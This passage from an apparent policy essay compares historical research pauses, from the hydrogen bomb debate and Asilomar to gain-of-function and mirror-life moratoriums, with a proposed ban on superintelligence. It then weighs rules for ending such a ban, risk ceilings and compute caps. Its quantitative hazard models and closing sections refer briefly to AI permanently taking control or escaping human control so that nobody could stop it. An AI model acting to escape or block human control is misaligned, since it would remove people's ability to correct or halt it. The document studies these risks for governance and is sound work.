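York, a physicist who had been the first director of a laboratory that designed hydrogen bombs, tried to estimate the risk of following the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and exploded a large bomb with a small fusion component in August 1953, as it actually did. In his scenario, the United States would have detected that explosion and responded with a crash programme of its own.

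| First full-scale hydrogen bomb test | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| Soviet Union | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In the worst plausible case, the two countries would have tested the weapon within a few months of each other. That gap would have mattered little, because turning a prototype into an arsenal usually takes several years and the Americans had more production capacity. The Americans would also have had a large stock of atomic bombs, including some with a yield of about half a megaton. York thinks the Soviet Union would probably have taken longer without the American test of 1952, which showed that a better design existed and may have left useful clues in its fallout.

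The best outcome would have been a delay long enough for Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control, to prevent the weapon altogether. York puts the chance of this at much less than even, but thinks the possible benefit was large enough to justify a small risk.

Strauss believed that waiting could have left the United States at the mercy of the Soviet Union. Some people who disliked the weapon also feared falling behind. The Nobel laureate Harold Urey, whom Arms Control Wonk (2011) quotes, concluded unhappily that losing the arms race would mean losing "our liberties". Bundy calls Strauss's claim almost certainly nonsense and accepts York's technical argument. But he thinks no president could have escaped severe political damage if the United States had held back alone and the Soviet Union had then appeared to make a breakthrough.

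Truman could not have known York's dates, which come from hindsight. But the advisory committee had already given his government the most important part of the argument, that American atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate against a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Waiting a year to explore a joint test ban would probably have done little military harm, even if Stalin had refused.

### Lessons for a tool-only period

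In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs, so any agreement had to take them away from it. During a tool-only period, nobody would have a superintelligence to give up. This is closer to the situation in 1949, when the United States and the Soviet Union could still have avoided the hydrogen bomb by not developing it. But the dispute over whether disarmament or inspection should come first could return, because powerful chips and AI models already exist. A government with fewer chips might demand that its rival shut down data centres before it admitted inspectors. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues deals with part of this problem by giving every country the same deadline for declaring its large clusters, whereas the Americans in 1946 never said when they would stop making bombs.

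Fermi and Rabi's method of verification would not work for AI, because a training run, unlike a hydrogen bomb test, does not produce fallout that other countries can detect. Detection might also come too late, since the first superintelligence could cause a catastrophe by itself. Inspections of chips and data centres are therefore much more important than inspections would have been for a hydrogen bomb test ban.

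York's conclusion that waiting would have done little harm also doesn't apply directly to AI. The United States could have relied on its atomic bombs if the Soviet Union cheated, and it would have had years to catch up. A country with the first superintelligence might gain a decisive lead much faster. But it might also lose control of the system, so winning the race would be less attractive than it was in 1950.

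In 1950, Truman's wish to keep the debate over the hydrogen bomb secret shortened a deliberation that could have continued for months. Secrecy had the opposite effect during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, when it gave Kennedy six days to think. Before deciding to build superintelligence, a government should require its advisers to present at least one plan for mutual restraint.

Both groups reasoned well despite the threat. Franck's group correctly forecast how short the American lead would be, and Oppenheimer's committee took only a weekend to make a sound estimate of the hydrogen bomb's prospects. But Franck's report reached officials after they had made up their minds, and there is no evidence that Acheson studied Fermi and Rabi's proposal.

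## Biology moratoriums, from Asilomar to mirror life

Biologists who worried about their own experiments could stop doing them, whereas the atomic scientists of the 1940s could only advise governments. Biologists have paused their work several times since 1974, and the best-known pauses lasted at least as long as the participants had promised. But only a few laboratories had to stop, they gave up little by waiting, and nearly all the danger came from the experiments themselves. Each of these conditions would help a ban on superintelligence much less.

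### The 1974 moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. They could put the combined molecule, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. The usual host was *E. coli*. Some strains live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, so an escaped laboratory strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread those genes to people.

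Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers of recombinant DNA. It turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already postponed one of his own experiments with a monkey tumour virus. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They advised caution, but not a halt, for experiments with ordinary animal DNA.

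They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, so nobody was agreeing to stop indefinitely.

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no violation came to light. Still, a biologist would have had to publish a forbidden experiment to get credit for it. The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done the most to develop the technique and were giving up their own head start.

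### Matching containment to risk

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast to decide whether to end the pause. Some wanted to drop it entirely, including James Watson, who had signed the letter. Most accepted a compromise, which Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Most of the work would resume, with containment matched as closely as possible to each experiment's estimated risk.

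| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that releases droplets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, low air pressure in the laboratory, weakened host bacteria |
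| High | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treated waste, rigorously tested host bacteria |

A few experiments stayed off limits because no existing laboratory seemed safe enough. They included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The most useful new idea at the meeting was to disable the bacteria. The chance that an experiment does harm is roughly

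R = e · s · d

where e is the chance that the bacteria escape, s is the chance that they survive outside the laboratory, and d is the chance that the survivors cause harm. In 1975 nobody could estimate d. But air locks and safety cabinets reduce e, and weakened bacteria reduce s, so biologists could make R small without knowing d. Berg and colleagues expected the weakened strains to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude.

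Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama spent more than a year developing such a strain, which depended on chemicals that are scarce in the gut. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued binding guidelines for the scientists it funded. It approved Curtiss's strain later that year. ORF Middle East traces the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide to the Asilomar meeting.

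The conference statement had recommended starting with strict rules and changing them as knowledge improved, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978. In one test, government scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found the DNA far less infectious in that form than the virus itself. The moratorium had lasted seven months, though researchers who wanted to do the most restricted experiments waited years.

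Ordinary gene copying caused none of the feared epidemics. The caution may still have been necessary, because biologists learned that the risk was low partly by working up from the safest experiments. The delay was also a small loss compared with the epidemics they feared.

### What Asilomar left out

The Asilomar organisers kept the agenda to laboratory safety and left out whether people should alter human genes, who would profit from the new techniques, and how armies might use them. The narrow agenda probably made it possible for participants to agree within four days. It also turned a question about what society should allow into a technical one that biologists could answer by themselves.

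Apart from the scientists, only a few lawyers and some journalists attended Asilomar. No one represented laboratory staff or people who lived near the laboratories. When Harvard planned a new laboratory in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium and appointed a panel of residents to study the matter. After months of hearings, the panel recommended letting the work go ahead under slightly stricter rules than the NIH's, and the council agreed in February 1977. The residents took longer than the scientists but reached much the same conclusion, which is some evidence that ordinary citizens can deliberate well about a technical danger.

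The omission of weapons was more serious. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was secretly starting a programme to genetically engineer deadlier pathogens, including antibiotic-resistant strains. Berg's letter had asked scientists not to give bacteria new resistance of this kind, but the moratorium restrained only open science. The Soviet government also joined the treaty banning biological weapons, which took effect a month after Asilomar, and broke it for years without other governments being able to prove it.

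Even in open science, compliance weakened when the rewards grew. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to copy the gene for insulin, which had obvious commercial value. The team used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and started again. The breach was minor, but it came less than three years after scientists had willingly given up whole lines of research.

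### The bird flu pauses

In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. An American advisory board asked the two teams to publish their findings without the details that would let others repeat the work.

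On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments, which they later extended to a year. Like the signatories of 1974, they included the people with the most to lose by stopping. This time, the dangerous viruses already existed, and the dispute was partly about how much information to publish. The advisory board reversed its advice in March, and both papers appeared in full that spring and summer.

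The pause gave governments time to write rules. In early 2013 the United States began requiring a special review before it funded experiments likely to make H5N1 spread between mammals. But the pause did not settle whether the experiments were worth doing. Researchers who ended the pause argued that H5N1 was evolving in nature and that delaying their work left the world less prepared for a pandemic, while critics replied that the experiments could start one.

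The dispute resumed in 2014, after the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention revealed that its staff might have inhaled live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. In October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. People call these gain-of-function experiments because they give a pathogen a new ability. The pause affected about 20 projects, several of which the NIH later exempted.

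The government commissioned an assessment of risks and benefits that ran to more than 1,000 pages. In December 2017 it lifted the pause and began reviewing individual projects before funding them. These reviews did not cover privately funded work. After three years, officials had settled who would decide and what they should consider, but reviewers could still disagree about particular experiments. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote another policy.

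A funding pause is easier to enforce than a voluntary one, because laboratories cannot do expensive work without money. It is also easier to extend. The White House set no end date for the 2014 pause, which lasted more than five times as long as the recombinant DNA moratorium.

### The warning against mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, but chemists can make some mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA. Other researchers are trying to build ordinary cells from non-living parts. Someone who combined the two methods could build a mirror cell.

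In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, explains that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. For example, the body usually has to cut a microbe's proteins into fragments before it starts producing antibodies, and mirror proteins have resisted this cutting in experiments. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones. Mirror bacteria would still find food, because some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form, and ordinary *E. coli* can live on these alone. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including humans.

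They rejected the Asilomar solution. Biologists could disable a mirror bacterium so that it would not survive outside a laboratory, but once it existed, someone else could remove the safeguards fairly easily, so s in the formula above would not stay low. Physical containment would not be enough in the long run either. If 20 laboratories each had a 0.1% annual chance of letting a dangerous strain escape, an escape would be more likely than not within 35 years. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could deploy them across the world's ecosystems.

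The benefits looked small. Mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended banning research aimed at creating mirror organisms, and said funders should refuse to pay for it. They would also bar two important steps toward such organisms, making a complete mirror genome and making a full set of mirror proteins. Work on mirror drugs and most research on synthetic cells would continue. A tool-only period would similarly bar one dangerous product and allow the useful work around it.

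Several of the scientists arguing against mirror life had themselves hoped to create it. Kate Adamala had worked towards a mirror cell but abandoned the project after studying the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*).

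Parts of the warning are still uncertain. David Bikard of the Institut Pasteur in Paris thinks mirror bacteria probably could survive in nature, but concedes that the natural environment might poison them. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on them, but the evidence that they could evade the immune system is less certain. Ireland notes that some researchers point out that glycans, the sugar chains that help immune systems tell the body's own cells from foreign ones, already vary in handedness between species. Scientists can study these questions without creating mirror bacteria. For instance, they could expose immune cells to mirror molecules, or put an ordinary bacterium in an environment made of mirror molecules to learn how a mirror bacterium would fare in ours.

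### Meetings and recommendations since the warning

In February 2025, 50 years after the original conference, some 300 people met at Asilomar to reassess it. They included ethicists and social scientists as well as biologists, and the agenda covered biological weapons, AI and organisms that people might release on purpose, most of which the 1975 organisers had avoided. Because the agenda was wider, participants drafted separate appeals for individuals to sign rather than one set of rules that everybody could follow. In 1975 a single funder could turn the scientists' conclusions into binding guidelines for most of the American laboratories concerned, but biotechnology has since spread to companies and universities worldwide.

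One of the appeals stated that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create it, as the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* does for superintelligence.

In June 2025, nearly 100 experts at the Institut Pasteur agreed that nobody should create mirror organisms, and many of the scientists involved wanted formal regulation as well as self-restraint. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Several American funders have refused to support the work, while Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* proposes a global forum to define "red lines" well before mirror life becomes feasible.

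These recommendations have not produced a binding ban. Ireland reported that, as of February 2026, no major scientific body had declared a moratorium. This disappointed the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who thought a halt on research aimed directly at mirror life was a simple request. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) concludes that synthetic cells do not generally bring new categories of risk, and treats mirror biochemistry as a neighbouring field. That makes a broad halt on synthetic cells unlikely.

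For now, researchers are holding back without a ban. As of July 2026, no group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) repeats the usual estimate that scientists could create one in 10 to 30 years. That estimate may be too long if AI tools speed up the design of cells.

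The main disagreement is over the steps towards a mirror cell. Ribosomes assemble proteins, and a mirror ribosome would make mirror drugs easier to produce but would also remove one of the largest obstacles to mirror life. Fady would rather nobody made one, though he could accept it if scientists never put it into a cell. Gérard Escher, an adviser at a Geneva science diplomacy foundation, argued for clear, narrow red lines at a panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

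A narrow ban is easier to agree on, but the research it permits can keep reducing the further work needed to create the danger. The UN board warns that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and put it within reach of more people. A limit on computing has the same weakness if research on algorithms remains legal.

### Why these pauses were easier

In 1974 only a few laboratories could do the experiments under moratorium, and their leaders knew one another. The bird flu pause depended mainly on two teams and their colleagues. Several of the world's richest companies aim to build superintelligence, and MIRI's draft treaty assumes that inspectors would have to track thousands or tens of thousands of specialists.

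Biologists who broke a pause risked their grants and reputations for a publication, perhaps a prize, and at most a lead of a few months. A government or company that broke a ban on superintelligence might expect a decisive advantage over all its rivals, and it could use the system secretly. The insulin case suggests that even a modest commercial reward can quickly weaken restraint.

Waiting was also safer for the biologists. Recombinant DNA research was not going to prevent nuclear war, so background risk gave them no reason to hurry. Stopping the experiments removed most of the relevant danger, and the delay only postponed knowledge and new medicines. Bird flu research was a partial exception, since a natural pandemic could have arrived during the pause. People in a tool-only period would face a far greater risk of catastrophe while they waited.

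Of these cases, mirror life most resembles superintelligence. A single release could be irreversible, containment might fail, and the warning came well before anyone could build it. But mirror life is much easier to give up than superintelligence, because hardly anyone expects to become rich or powerful by making mirror bacteria.

### Comparing the historical cases

| Case | Source of danger | Time available | Ability to defect | Verdict | How long it held |
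|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy, 1946 | Existing American bombs and a Soviet programme | About three years until the first Soviet test, though negotiators did not know this | High; the Soviet programme was secret | No agreement | Never took effect |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | A new weapon that a rival could also build | Years technically, but Truman took four months | High for research, lower for tests, which others could detect | Build it | No mutual pause |
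| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | The paused experiments | No outside deadline | Low in open science, high in secret weapons work | Resume with containment | Seven months, then years of stricter rules |
| Transmissible bird flu, 2012–13 | The altered viruses, published methods and natural flu | Uncertain, since a natural pandemic could start at any time | Low; few laboratories | Publish in full and resume under review | One year |
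| US gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Accidents with or misuse of enhanced viruses | No outside deadline | Low for funded projects, higher abroad or with private money | Review each project | Three years and two months |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | An organism that nobody has made | Perhaps 10 to 30 years | Low now, but rising as methods improve | Do not create it unless research shows it is safe | Two years so far, without a binding ban |

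Among the cases in the table, restraint held where defecting was difficult or brought little reward. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are not a fair sample. They are well known because prominent scientists or governments argued about them in public. Historians have less to study when researchers quietly drop an experiment or nobody proposes a pause.

Failed attempts also get less attention as models for later pauses. Time's *Doomsday* compares the 1974 moratorium with a few physicists' 1939 request to stop publishing atomic data. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared it irresponsible to create gene-edited babies before resolving the safety questions, and three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created some.

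This kind of selection can badly distort the apparent success rate. Suppose scientists attempted 20 pauses, of which five held, and later writers remembered four of the successes but only three of the failures. Pauses would seem to work 57% of the time, when the true figure was 25%. The record also can't include any case that ended in human extinction, because nobody would be left to write about it. A safe outcome in every known case is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous the next technology will be.

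## Rules for ending the wait

Some of the biologists' pauses had a planned review or end date, but the American funding pause of 2014 did not. A tool-only period would need its own rule for ending, because governments could probably enforce a ban on superintelligence for only one to three decades.

Governments could set a fixed date for ending the wait, require public consent or proof of safety first, tie the decision to background risk, or combine a ceiling on risk with a deadline. Somebody will have a reason to distort the measurement if the rule depends on measuring risk, and people may rush as any deadline approaches.

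### A fixed date

If a ban ends on a fixed date, nobody has to measure the danger to decide when to lift it, so nobody can end it early by misreporting the danger. But how dangerous a launch would be on that date depends on how well safety research has gone. Suppose launching a superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of destroying humanity, and the ban lasts ten years. The risk when the ban ends will be about 7% if research lowers it by a tenth each year, but about 18% if research lowers it by only a hundredth each year.

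Rival governments would also prepare for the end date. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if your rival does, but eventually only 10% if neither country rushes. Your best choice is then to rush if your rival does and hold back otherwise. A ban can last under these conditions as long as each government expects the other to keep it. Near a known end date, each would expect the other to start early, and the ban could collapse before it expired.

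Short deadlines can also weaken safety tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed rule under which a US government centre must evaluate each new model before release. If the centre doesn't finish in time, the developer may release the model anyway, so an understaffed centre would provide little protection.

Governments could instead set a review date and continue the ban unless they agree to lift it. This would remove most of the reason to rush, but the ban might never end. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes the opposite danger, that people stop AI development and later have to resume it from a worse position.

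### Proof of safety or public consent

The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for both scientific consensus on safety and public support. Neither condition includes a number, and the choice of one would make a large difference. If scientists required the launch risk to fall from 20% to 0.1%, they would wait 53 years if research lowered the risk by 10% a year, and 530 years if it lowered the risk by 1% a year. At a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of an existential catastrophe during the wait would be 5% in the first case and 41% in the second.

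Developers would gain by hiding evidence of danger, and opponents of superintelligence would gain by exaggerating it. Scientists could limit both kinds of distortion by agreeing beforehand on which tests count, as Bostrom's planner does when she bases the decision to launch on the results of repeated tests. But tests of weaker systems cannot fully establish how a superintelligence would behave.

Public consent is easier to measure but harder to interpret. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The poll doesn't show what evidence would persuade people to accept superintelligence. People could also consent to a dangerous launch or refuse a safe one, so consent should be required in addition to evidence of safety.

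Even with these conditions, there is a deadline as long as the ban is becoming harder to enforce. If getting the evidence or the consent takes 50 years and the ban fails after 20, someone may build superintelligence without either.

### A trigger tied to background risk

In Binder's model, waiting stops being worthwhile when the background hazard exceeds the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a successful launch. Governments could turn this into a rule and end the ban when the hazard passes a set level.

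Suppose that research has already reduced launch risk to 10% and is still cutting it by a tenth each year. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as the background hazard is below about 1.1% a year, so governments decide to launch if the hazard reaches that level. In calm years the hazard is 0.1%.

Then two nuclear powers clash at sea. Forecasters put the chance of nuclear war in the next two weeks at 5%, and they think one such war in five would lead to an existential catastrophe. So the chance of catastrophe is 1% in two weeks, or a hazard rate of 26% a year. This is more than 20 times the trigger, so the rule requires governments to end the ban and launch.

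Following the rule would be a mistake. Launching at once would give humanity a 90% chance of success. If governments waited out the crisis and the hazard returned to 0.1%, they could continue safety research for 23 years and have a 96% chance, even after allowing for the danger of the crisis. Also, nobody would have a superintelligence ready to launch within two weeks, and a crash programme to build one could look to a rival like preparation for war.

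If the hazard rose to 2% a year and stayed there, launching at once would be the best choice in the model. But if governments expected the hazard to return to 0.1%, launching at once would be better than waiting only if the hazard stayed at 2% for almost four years. A sensible trigger would therefore use the average hazard forecasters expect over several years, and would start a review of the ban instead of ending it.

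Even then, the measurement would be unreliable. In the 2024 study of nuclear risk, estimates by experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of five. A government that wanted to restart development could exaggerate the danger, or create it by provoking a crisis, while one that opposed superintelligence could understate the danger.

Triggers may work better for starting a pause than for ending one. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers respond together each time a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Testers can repeat an experiment on a model, which nobody can do with a nuclear crisis.

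### Proposals to slow the leading companies

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing the frontier", which means controlling how quickly the most capable AI advances. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for the AI Futures Project:

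| Option | Example | What auditors would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | That nobody is improving models |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How companies use their chips |
| Delay before models can do AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help | Which tasks count as AI research |
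| Ceiling on risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

Lifland and colleagues considered the risk ceiling the best option if governments could apply it well. A company could meet it by using safer methods or by slowing down. In their example, a ceiling reduces the chance that AI permanently takes control from 75% to about 40%. They acknowledged that a ceiling of 1% a month would still allow an enormous risk. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

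The following month, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He writes that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it for safety research, and that society needs more time to deliberate. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them, but he now considers existing models a rich source of evidence. If he is right, researchers could do useful work from the start of a tool-only period.

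Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, does not support a tool-only period. He calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement.

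### Promising both a ceiling and a deadline

A government that slows its own companies also has to worry about foreign rivals. Lifland and colleagues estimate that if American companies stopped, China would need about a year to catch up. Gan models whether a government can promise to keep the risk below a ceiling and delay development by no more than a year.

Capability, F, rises from 0, when AI can automate all software engineering, to 1, when it outperforms top experts. The monthly hazard of irreversibly losing control of AI is

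λ = (h(F) + k(F) · v) · e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard from using a model of a given capability for a month. The step hazard, k, is the danger of each gain in capability, and v is the speed of those gains. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of ln 2 (about 0.69) in S halves both hazards.

Gan sets the ceiling on the hazard at about 4.9% a month for three leading companies together. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which means an even chance of catastrophe in about a week. That hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it 5.8 times before the model is safe enough.

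Even with all their computing power on safety research, this would take 17.2 months. The 18-month path at full speed and the permitted 12-month delay together allow 30. Both promises are therefore possible only if

a · g · 30 ≥ ln(57)

where g is 0.236, the most safety knowledge researchers can gain in a month at the productivity the scenario assumes, and a is their true productivity as a share of that. Solving for a gives a minimum of 0.57. If safety research is only half as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

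The true minimum is higher, because companies also need computing power to develop the model. The plan that reduces the risk from 75% to 8% begins with a year of only safety research. Computing power quadruples in that year, so development then needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and safety research gets the rest. The plan works if a is at least 0.69. Gan cannot say whether any policy would work if a is between 0.57 and 0.69.

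Under the plan, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and get no service for the first 30 months. If the government could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as the scenario assumes, a different plan would reduce the loss to 4.1%. Better evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore be valuable even before it made any system safer.

The ceiling alone guarantees much less than the 8% figure suggests. Companies that stayed exactly at 4.9% a month for 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe. A cap on total risk would be clearer, but it would depend just as much on productive research.

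### Slowing down without learning

If safety research makes no progress, slowing down can raise the chance of catastrophe. The step hazard stays the same, but people spend more months using each dangerous model. In one of Gan's examples, a cap on capability research of 7.7% of computing power extends development from 18 months to 30. With no safety progress, this raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule allowing only older models to do AI research raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes near the end, when models are most dangerous.

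An early pause can lower the risk even if nobody learns anything. During a 12-month pause at the start, people use a relatively safe model while companies acquire more chips, so companies later pass through the more dangerous stages faster. The pause adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard but later avoids 0.201, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk instead.

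This result goes against the usual worry about overhang, but it assumes that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If hazard rises faster than that, rapid progress after the pause could cancel the benefit. Lifland and colleagues warn that AI could advance extremely fast after an international agreement collapses.

When research does produce safety knowledge, the value of one more month of pause is

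V = m · A − w

where m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of standing still for a month. At the start of the scenario, with the usual amount of safety research, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002. A month's pause therefore removes about 0.117 from the cumulative hazard. By month 16 the value is negative, because the current model is already very dangerous and little of the path remains.

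By the same equation, a nuclear crisis would have to add an existential hazard of almost 12% a month to w before an early pause stopped being worthwhile. This threshold is far above the 1.1% a year in the earlier example because Gan assumes that AI is much more dangerous and that safety research is much faster.

### Applying the model to decades

Gan models danger from AI itself over a couple of years near the frontier, not nuclear and biological risk over decades. The AI model at the start of his scenario has about a 0.24% chance of causing a catastrophe each month. If people used it for 20 years without any progress in safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 43%. A tool-only period should therefore begin before AI reaches that level, or researchers must keep making existing systems safer.

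The risk ceiling, the deadline and research productivity still constrain one another. Suppose governments want to reduce launch risk from 20% to 1%, a factor of 20. Since ln(20) is about 3, research has to lower the risk at a rate of at least 3/D a year, where D is the number of years the ban can last. That is 10% a year for a 30-year ban, 15% for a 20-year ban and 30% for a ten-year ban. If research is slower than that, governments will have to accept more risk or find a way to extend the ban.

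### Who measures the risk

How well a risk ceiling works depends heavily on who assesses the risk. Lifland and colleagues propose giving several outside groups employee-level access to AI companies and averaging their estimates. They expect companies to pressure the assessors to give low estimates, and they warn that a hostile government could use a subjective assessment to punish a company it disliked.

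Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators similar access. In his September essay, he concedes that the company still chooses what its risk reports include and omit, which Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, considers the essay's most important admission. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators invited by a company could report a problem but not make the company fix it.

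Critics also question Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, regards warnings of existential risk as marketing for the company. A leading company can gain from rules that hold back its competitors, and it can exaggerate the general danger of AI while understating the danger of its own models. These incentives are a good reason to have someone else measure the risk, but they don't show that the warnings are false, and many people without shares in Anthropic have given similar ones.

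By November, members of the AI Futures Project preferred limits on computing power, which auditors can check more objectively. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their chips and that independent auditors verify the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI by about a year. Larsen and Dean think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable policy.

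| Rule | Who measures the risk | Who might exaggerate it | Who might hide it | Would it cause a rush? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Nobody | People who want an extension | People who want the ban to end on time | Yes, as the date approaches |
| Proof of safety and public consent | Scientists and pollsters | Opponents of superintelligence | Developers | Only if the ban is failing |
| Background-risk trigger | Forecasters and intelligence agencies | Governments that want to launch | Governments that want to keep the ban | Yes, during a crisis |
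| Risk ceiling with a deadline | Outside assessors | Competitors or a hostile government | The company under assessment | Yes, if safety research is too slow |

A limit on computing power is easier to verify than any of these estimates of risk, and governments could use it to enforce the wait. But they could not use it to determine when a launch has become safe, so they would still need another rule for ending the wait.

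### The ability to stop again

Carlsmith argues for "building the brakes", by which he means that governments should build the ability to slow or stop AI development before they know whether they will need it. They would need inspectors, legal powers and agreements with other countries. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) similarly argues that governments should develop the capacity to regulate AI competently, but avoid heavy regulation in the short term.

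These preparations would be just as useful at the end of a tool-only period. If governments could stop development again, they could lift the ban in stages and check each new system before allowing a more capable one, rather than stake everything on a single decision. They would have to be able to stop development quickly, though, because a superintelligence that escaped human control might prevent anyone from doing so.

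Like Bostrom, Carlsmith lists polarisation and overhang among the drawbacks of restraint. He also worries that international restraint could concentrate power in the few governments or projects that control AI and give authoritarian states an advantage. A complete shutdown might even prevent the safety research it was meant to allow time for. He therefore accepts that some real plans for restraint could be worse than going ahead, even if AI still posed a substantial risk.

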